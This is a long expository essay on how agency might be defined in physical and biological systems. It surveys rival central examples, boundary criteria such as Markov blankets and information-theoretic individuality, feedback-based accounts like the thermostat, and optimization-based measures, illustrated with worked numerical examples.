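# Is there a central example of an agent? The difficulty of defining agency in physical and biological systems

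## What an agent is said to be, and what a central example would be for

Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists all use "agent" loosely to mean something that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. A person crossing the road to buy bread is an agent, but the road is not. Economists explain prices by the choices of agents, moral philosophers ask which agents deserve blame, and biologists use the word to separate what a swimming cell does from what merely happens to it. Researchers in these fields have no common definition of an agent. They also disagree about which real thing is the clearest example, and that disagreement is harder to attribute to wording.

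Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, describes the underlying difficulty in physical terms. The same laws of physics hold in a volume of space that contains a person and in one that doesn't, yet the two volumes behave differently. If the laws settle everything that happens in the volume with the person, it is unclear what it means to say that the person made something happen. An account of agency has to explain what the difference between the two volumes consists in.

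### Rival nominations

Most people would start with humans, because humans deliberate, can report what they were trying to do, and are the beings around whom everyday talk of wanting and deciding developed. Biehl calls a human "the primary example of an agent". Utrecht University's *Understanding agency, normativity and reasoning* calls it uncontested that humans have some capacity for agency, but leaves open whether animals, plants and machines do.

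Theorists of biological autonomy, who study how living things produce and maintain themselves, start with much smaller examples. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that even a minimal protocell, a network of chemical reactions inside a membrane that the network itself produces, can be a "paradigmatic example of genuine agency". On this view, the protocell has everything that agency requires, and people have the same thing with more layers. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) keeps this starting point and does not begin with robots, because a robot depends on other agents for its design and continued existence.

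Computer scientists define agents even more broadly. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth define an agent as something that acts in an environment, and the first edition's examples include the wind, gravity and a lamp alongside a person, a dog and a worm. The second edition dropped the wind and gravity from the list and added a corporation. The third edition (2023) lists worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, robots, humans, companies and countries, though a few lines later it still mentions wind and rain eroding a landscape as non-computational agents. Poole and Mackworth keep the definition broad deliberately, then single out "purposive" agents, which have preferences, and group all the others together as nature.

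Part of the disagreement comes from the traditions these writers work in. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2025) compares a notion of agency from analytic philosophy, which rests on intention, with one from enactivism. Enactivism is a school that explains minds by the self-sustaining activity of organisms, and the three-author definition of 2009 belongs to it. Someone who starts from intention will choose a human being as the central example, while someone who starts from self-maintenance will choose a cell. For an engineer who wants to know what a controller should do next, a thermostat is a good enough example.

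### What a central example does

A central example of an agent would be a real system that nearly everyone accepts as an agent and that clearly shows the features that make it one. Hydrogen served as a central example of an atom in early twentieth-century physics. Physicists had no general theory of atoms, but they agreed that hydrogen was one, and it was simple enough to calculate with. When Niels Bohr proposed his model in 1913, they could check it against hydrogen's known spectral lines. The model matched those lines well but failed for helium. Hydrogen gave physicists a shared subject before they had a definition, and a way to test proposals, but a theory built to fit it could still be wrong about other atoms.

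The study of agency is still at an early stage. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that looks for a mathematical account of agents, know roughly which part of the world they want to understand but are much less sure what about it matters. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair says that he and his colleagues aren't totally sure which thing they are studying, so they are still working out which mathematical objects to use. *We are confused about agency*, a post that disputes its own title, argues that agency is like life in having many forms and mechanisms, and that the confusions worth having are about particular aspects. The comparison is fair but limited, because biologists who disagree about whether viruses are alive still agree that bacteria and oak trees are. The rival nominations for a central example of an agent call into question whether agency has any such agreed case.

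A definition of agency can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a system that meets the definition but that hardly anyone would call an agent. Poole and Mackworth define an agent as something that acts in an environment. If "acts" means only "has effects", gravity is a false positive, and they once printed it as an example of an agent. A false negative is a system that most people would call an agent but that fails the definition. If agency required the ability to state one's reasons, a cat stalking a bird and a toddler reaching for a biscuit would both be false negatives. Tightening a definition to exclude gravity tends to increase the risk of excluding the cat too.

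Calling something a false positive requires already having a view about whether it is an agent, and better definitions won't change that. This does no harm with gravity and cats, but it does with thermostats. Barandiaran and colleagues would fault a definition for including thermostats, while Poole and Mackworth would fault one for excluding them. A central example matters so much because people who share one can argue about thermostats by asking how closely a thermostat resembles it and in what respects. Without one, each side simply rejects the other's definition.

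The choice of a central example can also mislead. Someone who starts from humans may mistake having a single body, a language or a sense of one's own past for part of agency, when it is only part of being human. Someone who starts from cells may make the same mistake about metabolism. Biehl names the human as the primary example but says that simple living organisms are sufficient for his research, which suggests that the example everyone accepts may not be the one that shows the features of agency clearly.

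### Two definitions

Barandiaran and colleagues begin by criticizing earlier definitions of an agent. In 1994, for instance, Pattie Maes defined an agent as a system that tries to fulfil goals in a complex, dynamic environment. This is true of agents, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether a given system is one, because the reader will be just as unsure whether it "tries" and whether it has "goals". Barandiaran and colleagues therefore start with a description they expect nobody to dispute, of a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms within an environment, and draw three conditions from it.

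*Individuality* requires that the system distinguish itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the boundary. *Interactional asymmetry* requires that the system be a source of its activity and not merely undergo what the environment does to it. *Normativity* requires that the activity be subject to a norm, a standard by which things go well or badly for the system itself. They hold that the three conditions are each necessary and jointly sufficient, and they test them on five cases.

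| Interaction | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| A person undergoing Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming in response to chemicals, under the control of its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

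Each row describes an interaction, not a thing. The kitten is presumably an agent when it pounces on a leaf, but it isn't the agent of its own warming. Under the full definition, a system is an agent *for a particular coupling* with its environment, meaning one particular way the two affect each other. Strictly, then, the central example would have to be a person doing something or a bacterium swimming toward food, rather than "the human" or "the bacterium".

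Barandiaran and colleagues then describe an organisation that would satisfy their conditions. It is a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other and helps sustain at least one other, so that any process would run down if cut off from the rest. The network also needs certain conditions in its environment to survive. If it alters the constraints on its exchanges with that environment in a way that helps maintain some of its own processes, it is an agent with respect to those exchanges. This definition avoids the circularity they complained of because it does not refer to goals, trying or action. It does not refer to life either. Living things that regulate their exchanges with the environment qualify, but the processes could in principle be patterns of neural activity or social habits.

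The case for sufficiency is weaker than the case for necessity. It rests mainly on Barandiaran and colleagues' remark that they find it very hard to conceive of a system that meets all three conditions and isn't an agent. The five cases do little to test this, because few people would dispute any of the verdicts except perhaps the last. A thermostat or a firm would have been a harder test. Barandiaran and colleagues do allow that the definition may need revision in the light of later results. Meanwhile, it has been used in biology. Militello (2019), in *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell*, uses the three criteria to ask what happens to a bacterium's agency when it settles inside another cell and loses the power to swim, and concludes that living in such an association restricts agency without necessarily abolishing it.

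Biehl uses a shorter working definition, in which an agent is an entity that perceives, acts and is goal-directed. He aims to give each of these words a mathematical meaning in a toy universe, a set of variables that all update step by step according to fixed probabilities. He proposes that an entity is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable, as half a living organism makes the other half very likely. A soap bubble also has this property, so being an entity isn't enough to be an agent. He also formally defines action and perception, but leaves goal-directedness for later work.

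Biehl cites the 2009 paper as a source for his definition, and the two definitions overlap, but they differ on perception and on where goals come from. Barandiaran and colleagues do not list perception as a condition, although a system could hardly regulate its exchanges without being sensitive to them in some way. More importantly, the word "goal-directed" does not require that the goal originate in the system. A thermostat registers the temperature, switches the heater, and tends toward the setting on its dial. It arguably meets Biehl's wording but hardly meets the normativity condition, since somebody else chose the setting and the thermostat is no worse off in a cold room.

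### The ideal agent

A different approach leaves real systems alone and describes in mathematics what a perfect agent would do. For Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a rational agent is one that "does the right thing", meaning, to a first approximation, whatever will make it most successful. Course notes from Simon Fraser University contain a sharper version for students to memorise: given what it has perceived and what it already knows, the agent selects the action that it can expect to do best by its performance measure. Decision theorists write the same idea as a formula. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

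$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

where $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes, $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and $U(o)$ is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. An expected utility maximiser always takes an action for which the sum is highest.

Suppose a fox can hunt along a hedgerow, with a 30% chance of a vole, or raid a bin, with a 90% chance of scraps. It values the vole at 10, the scraps at 4, and going hungry at 0. The expected value is 0.3 × 10 = 3 for the hedgerow and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for the bin, so the ideal fox raids the bin. If voles become more plentiful and the chance of catching one rises above 36%, it should switch to the hedgerow. At the original chances, it should also switch if the value of scraps drops to 1 because they won't get it through the night. The ideal fox's choice therefore depends on both what it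 expects and what it values, and an observer who sees only the choice can't determine either one separately.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends this to an agent that does not know its environment at the start. The agent considers every computable hypothesis about what its actions will lead to, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation ranges over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no general method can identify which ones.

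The expected utility maximiser is not a physical thing either. It needs a probability for every outcome of every action open to it and a set of values that never conflict, and it has to finish the calculation in time to act. Poole and Mackworth point out that real agents have finite memory and limited time. An ideal agent can still serve as a standard of comparison, which is how Altair uses AIXI. It can't be the central example, because the problem was to say what distinguishes some volumes of physical space from others, and an ideal agent is a formula that doesn't occupy physical space.

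### The test cases

A definition of agency should be tested against several examples, and these eleven together challenge most definitions. A stone stays where it is until something moves it, and a definition that counts it as an agent has a serious problem. A ball in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. A candle flame keeps itself burning by melting the wax that feeds it. A thermostat holds a room near a temperature that someone else chose. A virus can be copied only by the machinery of a cell it has infected, whereas a bacterium runs its own metabolism and can swim toward food. A slime mould has no neurons but can find a short path between two food sources. An ant colony exploits food in ways that no single ant could. Ordinary speakers usually count a cat or a human as an agent without hesitation. A firm signs contracts and carries out plans, although individual people do all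 the thinking behind them.

Altair gives a different list in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. He explains that a field without settled theories has to work with a collection of confusing phenomena, along with phenomena that older theories already explain well and that any new framework must also explain. His collection, which he uses for optimisation as well as agency, includes numerical optimisation, a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps the water in, a gas at equilibrium, biological evolution, humans, AI systems and, last, the entire universe, which has nothing outside it to act on.

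## Where an agent begins and ends

An agent acts on its surroundings, so a definition of agency has to separate the agent from the surroundings before it can describe any action. Suppose a cat pushes a cup off a table. If the cup counts as part of the cat, the cat has only moved itself. Barandiaran and colleagues list individuality first among their three conditions for agency. Biehl starts from an "entity" because without one nobody can say which perceptions and actions belong together over time.

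The laws of physics don't separate an agent from its surroundings. An oxygen molecule obeys the same laws in the air, in the lung and in the blood. Somebody who could track every particle in a room would still need a rule for deciding which ones made up the cat. The skin isn't a reliable guide either. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that one human body contains 37 trillion microbes and 30 trillion human cells.

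### Markov blankets

The best-known rule comes from statistics. It divides the variables that describe a situation into internal states $I$, external states $E$ and a set $B$ between them. $B$ is a *Markov blanket* if

$$P(I,E\mid B)=P(I\mid B)\,P(E\mid B)$$

An observer who knows the state of the Markov blanket can learn nothing more about the internal state from the external state, or about the external state from the internal state. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* illustrates this with a brain, whose blanket is made up of the sense organs and muscles, and a bacillus, whose blanket is made up of the cell membrane and actin filaments.

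A chain of three variables shows how the condition works. Let $E$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. $B$ copies $E$ but gets it wrong 10% of the time, and $I$ copies $B$ with the same error rate. $I$ and $E$ then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so they are far from independent. But suppose an observer learns that $B=1$. The joint probabilities become:

| Given $B=1$ | $E=1$ | $E=0$ | Total |
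|---|---|---|---|
| $I=1$ | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| $I=0$ | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

Every entry is the product of its row total and its column total, as the condition requires. The case $B=0$ works the same way with the labels swapped. $I$ and $E$ are correlated only through $B$.

The same numbers could describe a stone. Let $E$ be whether the air around it is warm, $B$ whether its surface is warm, and $I$ whether its core is warm. A more realistic stone also meets the condition. Its atoms push and pull mainly on their near neighbours, so at thermal equilibrium the core is independent of the air given the state of any layer between them that is thicker than the range of those forces. That layer could be at the surface, a centimetre further in, or in the air around the stone. The condition therefore doesn't single out the stone's surface as its boundary, and it doesn't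 distinguish stones from bacteria.

The interior of a large stone has states of its own, since the core can stay cold for hours after the sun has warmed the outside. One could argue that a stone has no real interior because a push on one face moves the whole thing almost at once, but heat spreads through it much more slowly.

The three-variable chain also leaves out time. Suppose that at each step the air keeps its previous state, the surface copies the previous state of the air, and the core copies the previous state of the surface, each with a 10% chance of error. If the surface is warm now, the air is warm with probability 0.82 and the core with probability 0.705. If the air and core were independent given the surface's current state, both would be warm with probability 0.578, but the actual figure is 0.615. The core retains information about earlier weather that the surface has lost,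 so an observer can still learn something about the air from the core. If the observer knows the surface's whole history, the air and core are independent again. Whether this stone has a Markov blanket depends on whether the blanket means the surface at one moment or the surface over time.

### The free energy principle

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, built a general theory of living things around the Markov blanket and called it the free energy principle. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018), which Friston co-wrote, divides the blanket into sensory states and active states. The outside world affects the interior through the sensory states, and the interior affects the outside world through the active states. A spider on its web, for instance, senses a fly only through the vibrations that reach its legs, and it can change what is outside only by moving.

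Free energy here is a quantity from information theory, and it has two parts:

$$\text{free energy}=\text{surprise}+\text{mismatch}$$

Surprise measures how improbable the system's sensory states are for a system of its kind. Mismatch measures how far the probabilities implicit in the internal states differ from those that the blanket's states would justify. Free energy is the sum of the two, and mismatch can't be negative, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low. According to Kirchhoff and colleagues, any system with a Markov blanket tends on average to reduce its free energy. They interpret changes in its internal states that reduce mismatch as perception, and changes in its active states that reduce surprise as action.

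On this interpretation, anything with a Markov blanket is at least a rudimentary agent, one that gathers evidence for its own existence. Kirchhoff and colleagues recognise the difficulty that coupled pendulums then qualify, although few people would call them autonomous. They therefore distinguish "mere" active inference, which the pendulums perform, from "adaptive" active inference, which requires a system to modulate its own coupling to the environment. This restriction is sensible, but it makes regulation the criterion for agency, and Barandiaran and colleagues arrived at regulation without using Markov blankets.

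Kirchhoff and colleagues also argue that Markov blankets nest. Organelles have them, and so do cells, people, and even larger systems that include parts of the local environment. This seems right as biology, but we can't use the presence of a blanket to decide which layer is the agent's boundary, because every layer has one.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) objects that the term "Markov blanket" is used for two different ideas. Baltieri (2021), one of the paper's four authors, explains in a summary that the term began as a technical concept in Bayesian inference, and that work on the free energy principle turned it into a definition of the boundary between agent and environment. The paper calls the original concept a *Pearl blanket*, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the later one a *Friston blanket*. A Pearl blanket is a feature of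 a model. It determines which variables a statistician can ignore when she predicts another one, and it may change if she adds variables to the model. Finding a Pearl blanket is therefore weak evidence that the organism being modelled has a boundary in the same place.

Their critics and allies disagree about this distinction. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it exposes a real danger but prefer a continuum between useful fictions and real boundaries. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) locates the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", while *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) maintains that Friston blankets can't do what supporters of the principle expect.

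In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) showed that several published definitions of the Markov blanket are not equivalent, and that crucial steps in the mathematical argument from blankets to free energy fail without extra assumptions that earlier papers had left unstated. They also gave a counterexample to the original free energy lemma, on which the argument relied. They don't think these errors rule out the general idea, but the errors do mean that identifying a boundary between a system's inside and outside is not enough to establish that the system minimises free energy.

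Supporters have replied by revising what counts as a blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers Raja and colleagues, who argued that the principle requires a blanket and some interesting systems have none, so the principle does not cover them. The paper accepts the logic but denies that any interesting system lacks a blanket, on the grounds that essentially all systems acquire blankets "in the appropriate sense" as the number of their dimensions grows. These "soft" blankets need not seal the inside off completely, and they may accommodate even a candle flame. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) traces many of the criticisms to an earlier focus on static blankets and proposes blankets that can move, as the edge of an organism does.

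Moving blankets are an improvement for following an organism through space. Soft blankets preserve the scope of the free energy principle but make it less useful as a test of agency, because if essentially everything has a blanket, having one can't distinguish a cat from the air around it.

### How well a system predicts itself

Krakauer and colleagues look for boundaries in a different place. They propose that an individual is a collection of things that carries information from its own past into its future, and they treat individuality as a matter of degree. Their measures use *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let $S_n$ be the state of a candidate system at step $n$, and $E_n$ the state of its environment. They define

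$$A^{*}=I(S_{n+1};S_n),\qquad A=I(S_{n+1};S_n\mid E_n),\qquad nC=I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n)$$

*Organismal individuality*, $A^{*}$, is the information that the system's present state gives about its next state. *Colonial individuality*, $A$, is the information it gives when the state of the environment is already known. *Environmental determination*, $nC$, is the information that the environment gives about the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. Here $I$ stands for mutual information and no longer for internal states.

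Four one-bit systems show how these come apart. The copying errors are again 10%, and both values are equally likely at the start.

| How the system gets its next state | $A^{*}$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| It copies its own last state | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| It copies an environment that changes at random | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| It copies an environment that never changes | 0.32 | 0 | 0.21 |
| It becomes 1 if its state differs from a random environment's, and 0 otherwise, without error | 0 | 1 | 1 |

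Neither the last system nor its environment is enough on its own to predict the system's future, but the two together determine it completely. Krakauer and colleagues expect colonies and many microbes to depend on their surroundings in a similar way.

The other rows raise doubts about $A^{*}$ as a guide to agents. A scratch on a stone behaves like the first system, since a stone with a scratch today will very probably have one tomorrow. The third system has no memory of its own, yet it scores 0.32 because its environment is steady. Similarly, a thermometer's last reading predicts its next one in a room at constant temperature. Krakauer and colleagues found a related pattern in simulations where the environment had a memory, and they describe the system as adapting to its environment. That may be a fair description of an organism, but not of a thermometer, which doesn't adapt to the room.

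Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, an earlier version of the same work, describe how to find a boundary with these measures. The method starts with a few variables and adds more until the additions no longer improve how well the system's state predicts its future. Adding an animal's metabolism to a description of its muscles should improve the prediction a good deal, but adding a second animal's legs probably won't. They concede that the result depends on the choice of variables and time scale. They also say that individuals need some mechanism for correcting errors, which helps separate biological cases from merely physical ones. So a long-lasting scratch would not meet all their criteria, although it scores well on their formula.

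The 2020 paper adds the more serious qualification that $A^{*}$ and $A$ never fall as the system grows. Two unrelated copies of the first system in the table, treated as one system, score 1.06 bits, twice as much as either alone. By this measure, two strangers in different countries make a better individual than either of them alone. Krakauer and colleagues say that a precise boundary would need an added penalty for size, but they don't specify one. In borderline cases, where the individual ends therefore depends on the penalty chosen.

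Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, made one such choice and adjusted the scores for group size. They simulated ecosystems in which each species' success depended on the populations of the others, with 10,000 runs of 100,000 generations at each mutation rate. At rates up to 0.03, groups of five or six species were the best predictors of their own future. At 0.042 and 0.045, single species were better predictors than any group, and beyond roughly 0.05 no stable populations remained. Rajpal and colleagues call this self-prediction by groups "information-theoretic agency". The result is good evidence that groups of species can persist as units, but much weaker evidence that such groups are agents, because a group can have a predictable future without doing anything to bring it about.

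### The glider in the Game of Life

Better knowledge of the underlying laws may not settle where things end. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a good test case because its laws fit in two sentences. On a grid of square cells, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three becomes alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that changes shape and, after four steps, reappears one cell further along a diagonal. After twelve steps it occupies none of the cells where it began. Most people who watch one see a single thing moving across the grid, but it is harder to say where its edge is. The edge could enclose just the five live cells, the three-by-three square around them, or that square and the empty cells that must stay empty for the glider to survive. The rules work equally well whichever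 boundary we choose.

Markov blankets don't help much here, because every three-by-three square on the grid has one, including the empty squares. A square's next state depends only on itself and the ring of 16 cells around it, so for one step the ring screens the square from the rest of the grid.

Randall Beer, whose analysis Biehl discusses, derived a boundary for the glider from its organisation, the way its parts keep reproducing the conditions for one another. The same approach works for two simpler patterns, the block and the blinker. Beer did not give a general definition, and he noted that cases where the organisation breaks down briefly would require further decisions. For example, when two gliders collide and one emerges, the laws determine the state of every cell but not whether the emerging glider is one of the originals.

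Biehl's patterns in space and time are meant to solve this problem. A method that finds objects separately at each step has to match them up afterwards, and this usually fails when similar objects collide. A fixed set of variables won't do either, since the glider keeps moving to new cells. Biehl therefore takes a complete pattern $x$, divides it into parts $x_b$, and computes

$$\log_2\frac{P(x)}{\prod_b P(x_b)}$$

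for every possible division. If the smallest result is above zero, the pattern holds together however one divides it, and it counts as an entity.

One weakness of this approach is that it can count the stone and the air together as an entity. In the first chain, the pattern "warm air, warm surface, warm core" qualifies because its smallest value is 0.85 bits. The calculation is also infeasible for large systems without major approximations, as Biehl acknowledges.

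Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, adds a test that relies on interfering with the grid. Two identical gliders contain the same information, so comparing their contents cannot tell them apart. But changing a cell in one affects only that glider's future, as long as the two stay apart, so the intervention distinguishes them. Interventions of this kind can also track an individual through a division.

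Measuring information flow doesn't always yield a boundary. Doubrovinski studied a rule under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1. Any pattern that fits in a square then splits into four copies that travel apart. He asked whether information about changes just outside a four-by-four square leaks into the region where one of its copies arrives. With a margin two cells wide, none leaked at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, but at some other steps the outside influenced all 16 bits that the region could hold. The results are the same for every square of that size, whether or not it contains an interesting pattern, so this universe has no preferred individuals. Doubrovinski thinks a rule that produced them would need membranes that repair themselves after damage, and he leaves constructing one as an open problem.

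### Lichens, aspens and gut microbes

Biologists disagree about how to count organisms, even though organisms have membranes that repair themselves. A lichen looks like a single plant but consists of a fungus living with algae or photosynthetic bacteria. Pando, a stand of quaking aspen in Utah, has tens of thousands of trunks growing from one root system. A geneticist may count Pando as one organism, but a forester who studies how trunks compete for light will want to count the trunks. Outside a cell, a virus is a small, well-defined particle, but inside one, the active parasite consists largely of components that the host's genes encode. Krakauer and colleagues call viruses "chimerical individuals."

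In *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals*, Stencel (2026) sorts such cases with two questions. The first is whether the parts share an evolutionary interest, so that whatever helps some of them survive and reproduce helps the rest. The second is whether a part can leave and live alone or join another system. A cat is a clear individual on both counts. Its cells succeed only if the cat does, and a neuron can't live alone or join another cat. Gut bacteria often benefit from a healthy host, but many of them can pass to another one. Lichens are a mixed case, since some of the algae can live alone while the fungus usually doesn't. Stencel concludes that evolutionary biology needs two kinds of individual, and he distinguishes both from agents.

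The hard cases suggest that the useful boundary depends on which activity we are considering, not that cats lack boundaries. The microbes in a cow's stomach belong to the system that digests grass, but an account of how the cow finds the gate can leave them out. This fits the view of Barandiaran and colleagues that a system is an agent for a particular coupling with its environment. Because the boundary varies with the activity, an account of agency can tolerate some vagueness about where the agent stops.

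A boundary criterion alone does not exclude much. It can rule out a puff of smoke that has mixed into the air of a room, because the smoke's earlier shape soon stops predicting anything about it. Biehl's version also rules out an arbitrary pair, such as a cat's ear and a distant streetlamp, because neither makes the other more probable. But stones and soap bubbles still meet the criterion. Also requiring the same matter to stay inside the boundary would exclude the wrong things, since a stone keeps its atoms far longer than a cat does.

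## Steering toward an outcome: balls, bubbles, thermostats and bacteria

Stones have boundaries, but they don't steer toward anything. A cat that wants its dinner will usually reach the kitchen whether it starts in the garden or upstairs, and if one door is shut it will try another. This suggests defining an agent as anything that reliably brings about some outcome. The definition depends only on behaviour, so we can apply it without finding beliefs or desires inside a system. The problem is that it also counts a ball in a bowl as an agent, because the ball reliably reaches the bottom.

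### Feedback and the thermostat

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to give purpose a place in science by linking it to feedback. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. The paper concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague, so it picks out a narrower class, in which the difference between the object's present state and the final condition controls what the object does next, in a way that tends to shrink the difference. Engineers call this negative feedback. A torpedo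 that homes on its target has it, but a clock doesn't, because its hands move in an orderly way without heading for any final position. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but falls outside the narrower class, because it is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it once it has begun.

A thermostat is a household example of negative feedback. Its sensor responds to the temperature of the air. When the air is colder than the setting on the dial, a switch closes and the heater runs. The heater warms the air, and when the temperature rises slightly above the setting, the switch opens and the heater turns off.

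We can see what the feedback contributes by comparing the thermostat with a timer that runs the same heater for half of every hour. Suppose the heater keeps the room 20 degrees warmer than the air outside if it runs all the time, and 10 degrees warmer if it runs half the time. With the thermostat set to 20 °C, the average temperatures are:

| Outside | Room with timer | Room with thermostat | Share of time the thermostat runs the heater |
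|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 50% |
| 5 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C | 75% |
| 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | 100% |
| −5 °C | 5 °C | 15 °C | 100% |

The timer produces the right temperature only when it is 10 °C outside, while the thermostat does so across a range of weather and fails only when the heater is already running all the time.

Feedback can also increase the error. If the correction is too strong or too late, the system overshoots, then overshoots further in the other direction. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with a diseased cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

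Feedback seems to separate the thermostat from the ball, but their behaviour can be identical. A ball in a bowl of treacle creeps toward the bottom at a speed roughly proportional to its distance from it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-k\,(x-x^{*})$$

Here $x$ is the ball's position, $x^{*}$ is the bottom, and $k$ depends on the bowl and the treacle. If $x$ is instead the temperature of a room and $x^{*}$ the setting on a dial, the same equation describes a heating and cooling system that works harder the further the room is from the setting. An observer who has only a record of $x$ over time can't tell which system produced it, but interfering with the parts reveals the difference. An ice cube held against the temperature sensor will make the heater run in a room that is already hot. Nothing similar can be done to the ball, because it has no separate part that registers its position.

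### Targets and basins

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) requires reliability but not a feedback loop. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states, the *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller *target set*, even when something disturbs it on the way. A team of people building a house is an optimizing system, because if somebody removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back. Colliding billiard balls aren't one, because moving one ball changes where the balls come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

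A ball in a valley also meets the definition, and Flint accepts this. He treats the difference between the ball and the builders as a matter of degree. The ball will still reach the bottom after a push, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier. The valley with the robot recovers from more kinds of disturbance, so it is the more robust optimizing system.

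The robot also makes the system easier to redirect. A tiny change to its memory could make it push the ball uphill, whereas no tiny change to the valley would make the ball roll somewhere else. Flint calls this property *retargetability* and suggests that it may indicate something like agency. As it stands, though, it can't be a scale of agency, because a thermostat can be retargeted by turning the dial, while a cat is more of an agent and much harder to retarget.

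Flint defines optimizing systems, not agents. He applies his definition to whole systems, such as the ball with its valley, and doesn't assume that they divide into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. His main example is a tree, which grows to full size from a seed and can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down at the base. No part of the tree does the optimizing for the rest. He counts the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. Finding agents with his definition would still require a rule for picking out which part of the system is the agent.

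The biologist Daniel McShea uses a similar pair of properties in *Upper-directed systems* (2012). *Persistence* is a system's tendency to return to its path after a disturbance, and *plasticity* is its tendency to find that path from many starting points. A ball in a bowl has both to some extent, so they are more useful for ranking systems than for excluding the ball. McShea also argues that something larger that surrounds a system guides it, as a gradient of food guides a bacterium. If he is right, the ball and the bacterium have more in common than most people would expect, since the bowl guides the ball in much the same way.

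### Optimization power

Yudkowsky proposed ranking systems by how small a target they hit. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a list of possible outcomes in order of preference and counts those at least as good as the one that occurred:

$$\text{optimization power}=-\log_2\frac{\text{outcomes ranked at least as good}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}$$

For example, reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good. Each additional bit halves that fraction.

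If a valley is divided into 1,024 cells of equal area, with lower cells ranked above higher ones, a ball that settles in the lowest cell scores $-\log_2(1/1024)=10$ bits. A bacterium that reaches the richest eighth of its field scores $-\log_2(1/8)=3$ bits. The ball scores higher, although hardly anyone would call it the better example of an agent.

Part of the problem is that the score depends on how finely we divide the valley. If we divide it into four cells, the ball scores 2 bits, less than the bacterium. If we divide it into about a million, the ball scores 20 bits, even though it does the same thing in both cases. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the score is mostly a function of the size of the problem space, and for the ball this is true.

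The ranking of outcomes is also a problem, because a stone lying in one of the 1,024 cells scores 10 bits too if someone ranks that cell first. Yudkowsky anticipates this by requiring that a statement of what a system prefers, and how good it is at getting it, shorten the total description of what happens. Naming the stone's cell takes 10 bits and saves 10 bits, so the description gets no shorter. The ball does better because "lower is better" is a short rule that saves about 1,000 bits over a hundred drops.

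Yudkowsky has another condition that does exclude the ball. We are justified in talking about optimization only if no better description avoids it. We don't need to suppose that a coin which always lands heads wants to land heads, and we can likewise predict the ball's motion from gravity and friction without mentioning preferences. The drawback is that the answer depends on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict human beings mechanically and might not need to ascribe goals to them. Daniel Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, objects that such a definition fails for anyone who has an algorithm's source code and can calculate what it will do. Someone who reads the code of a route-finding program may be able to predict its output, but the program still searches for the best route.

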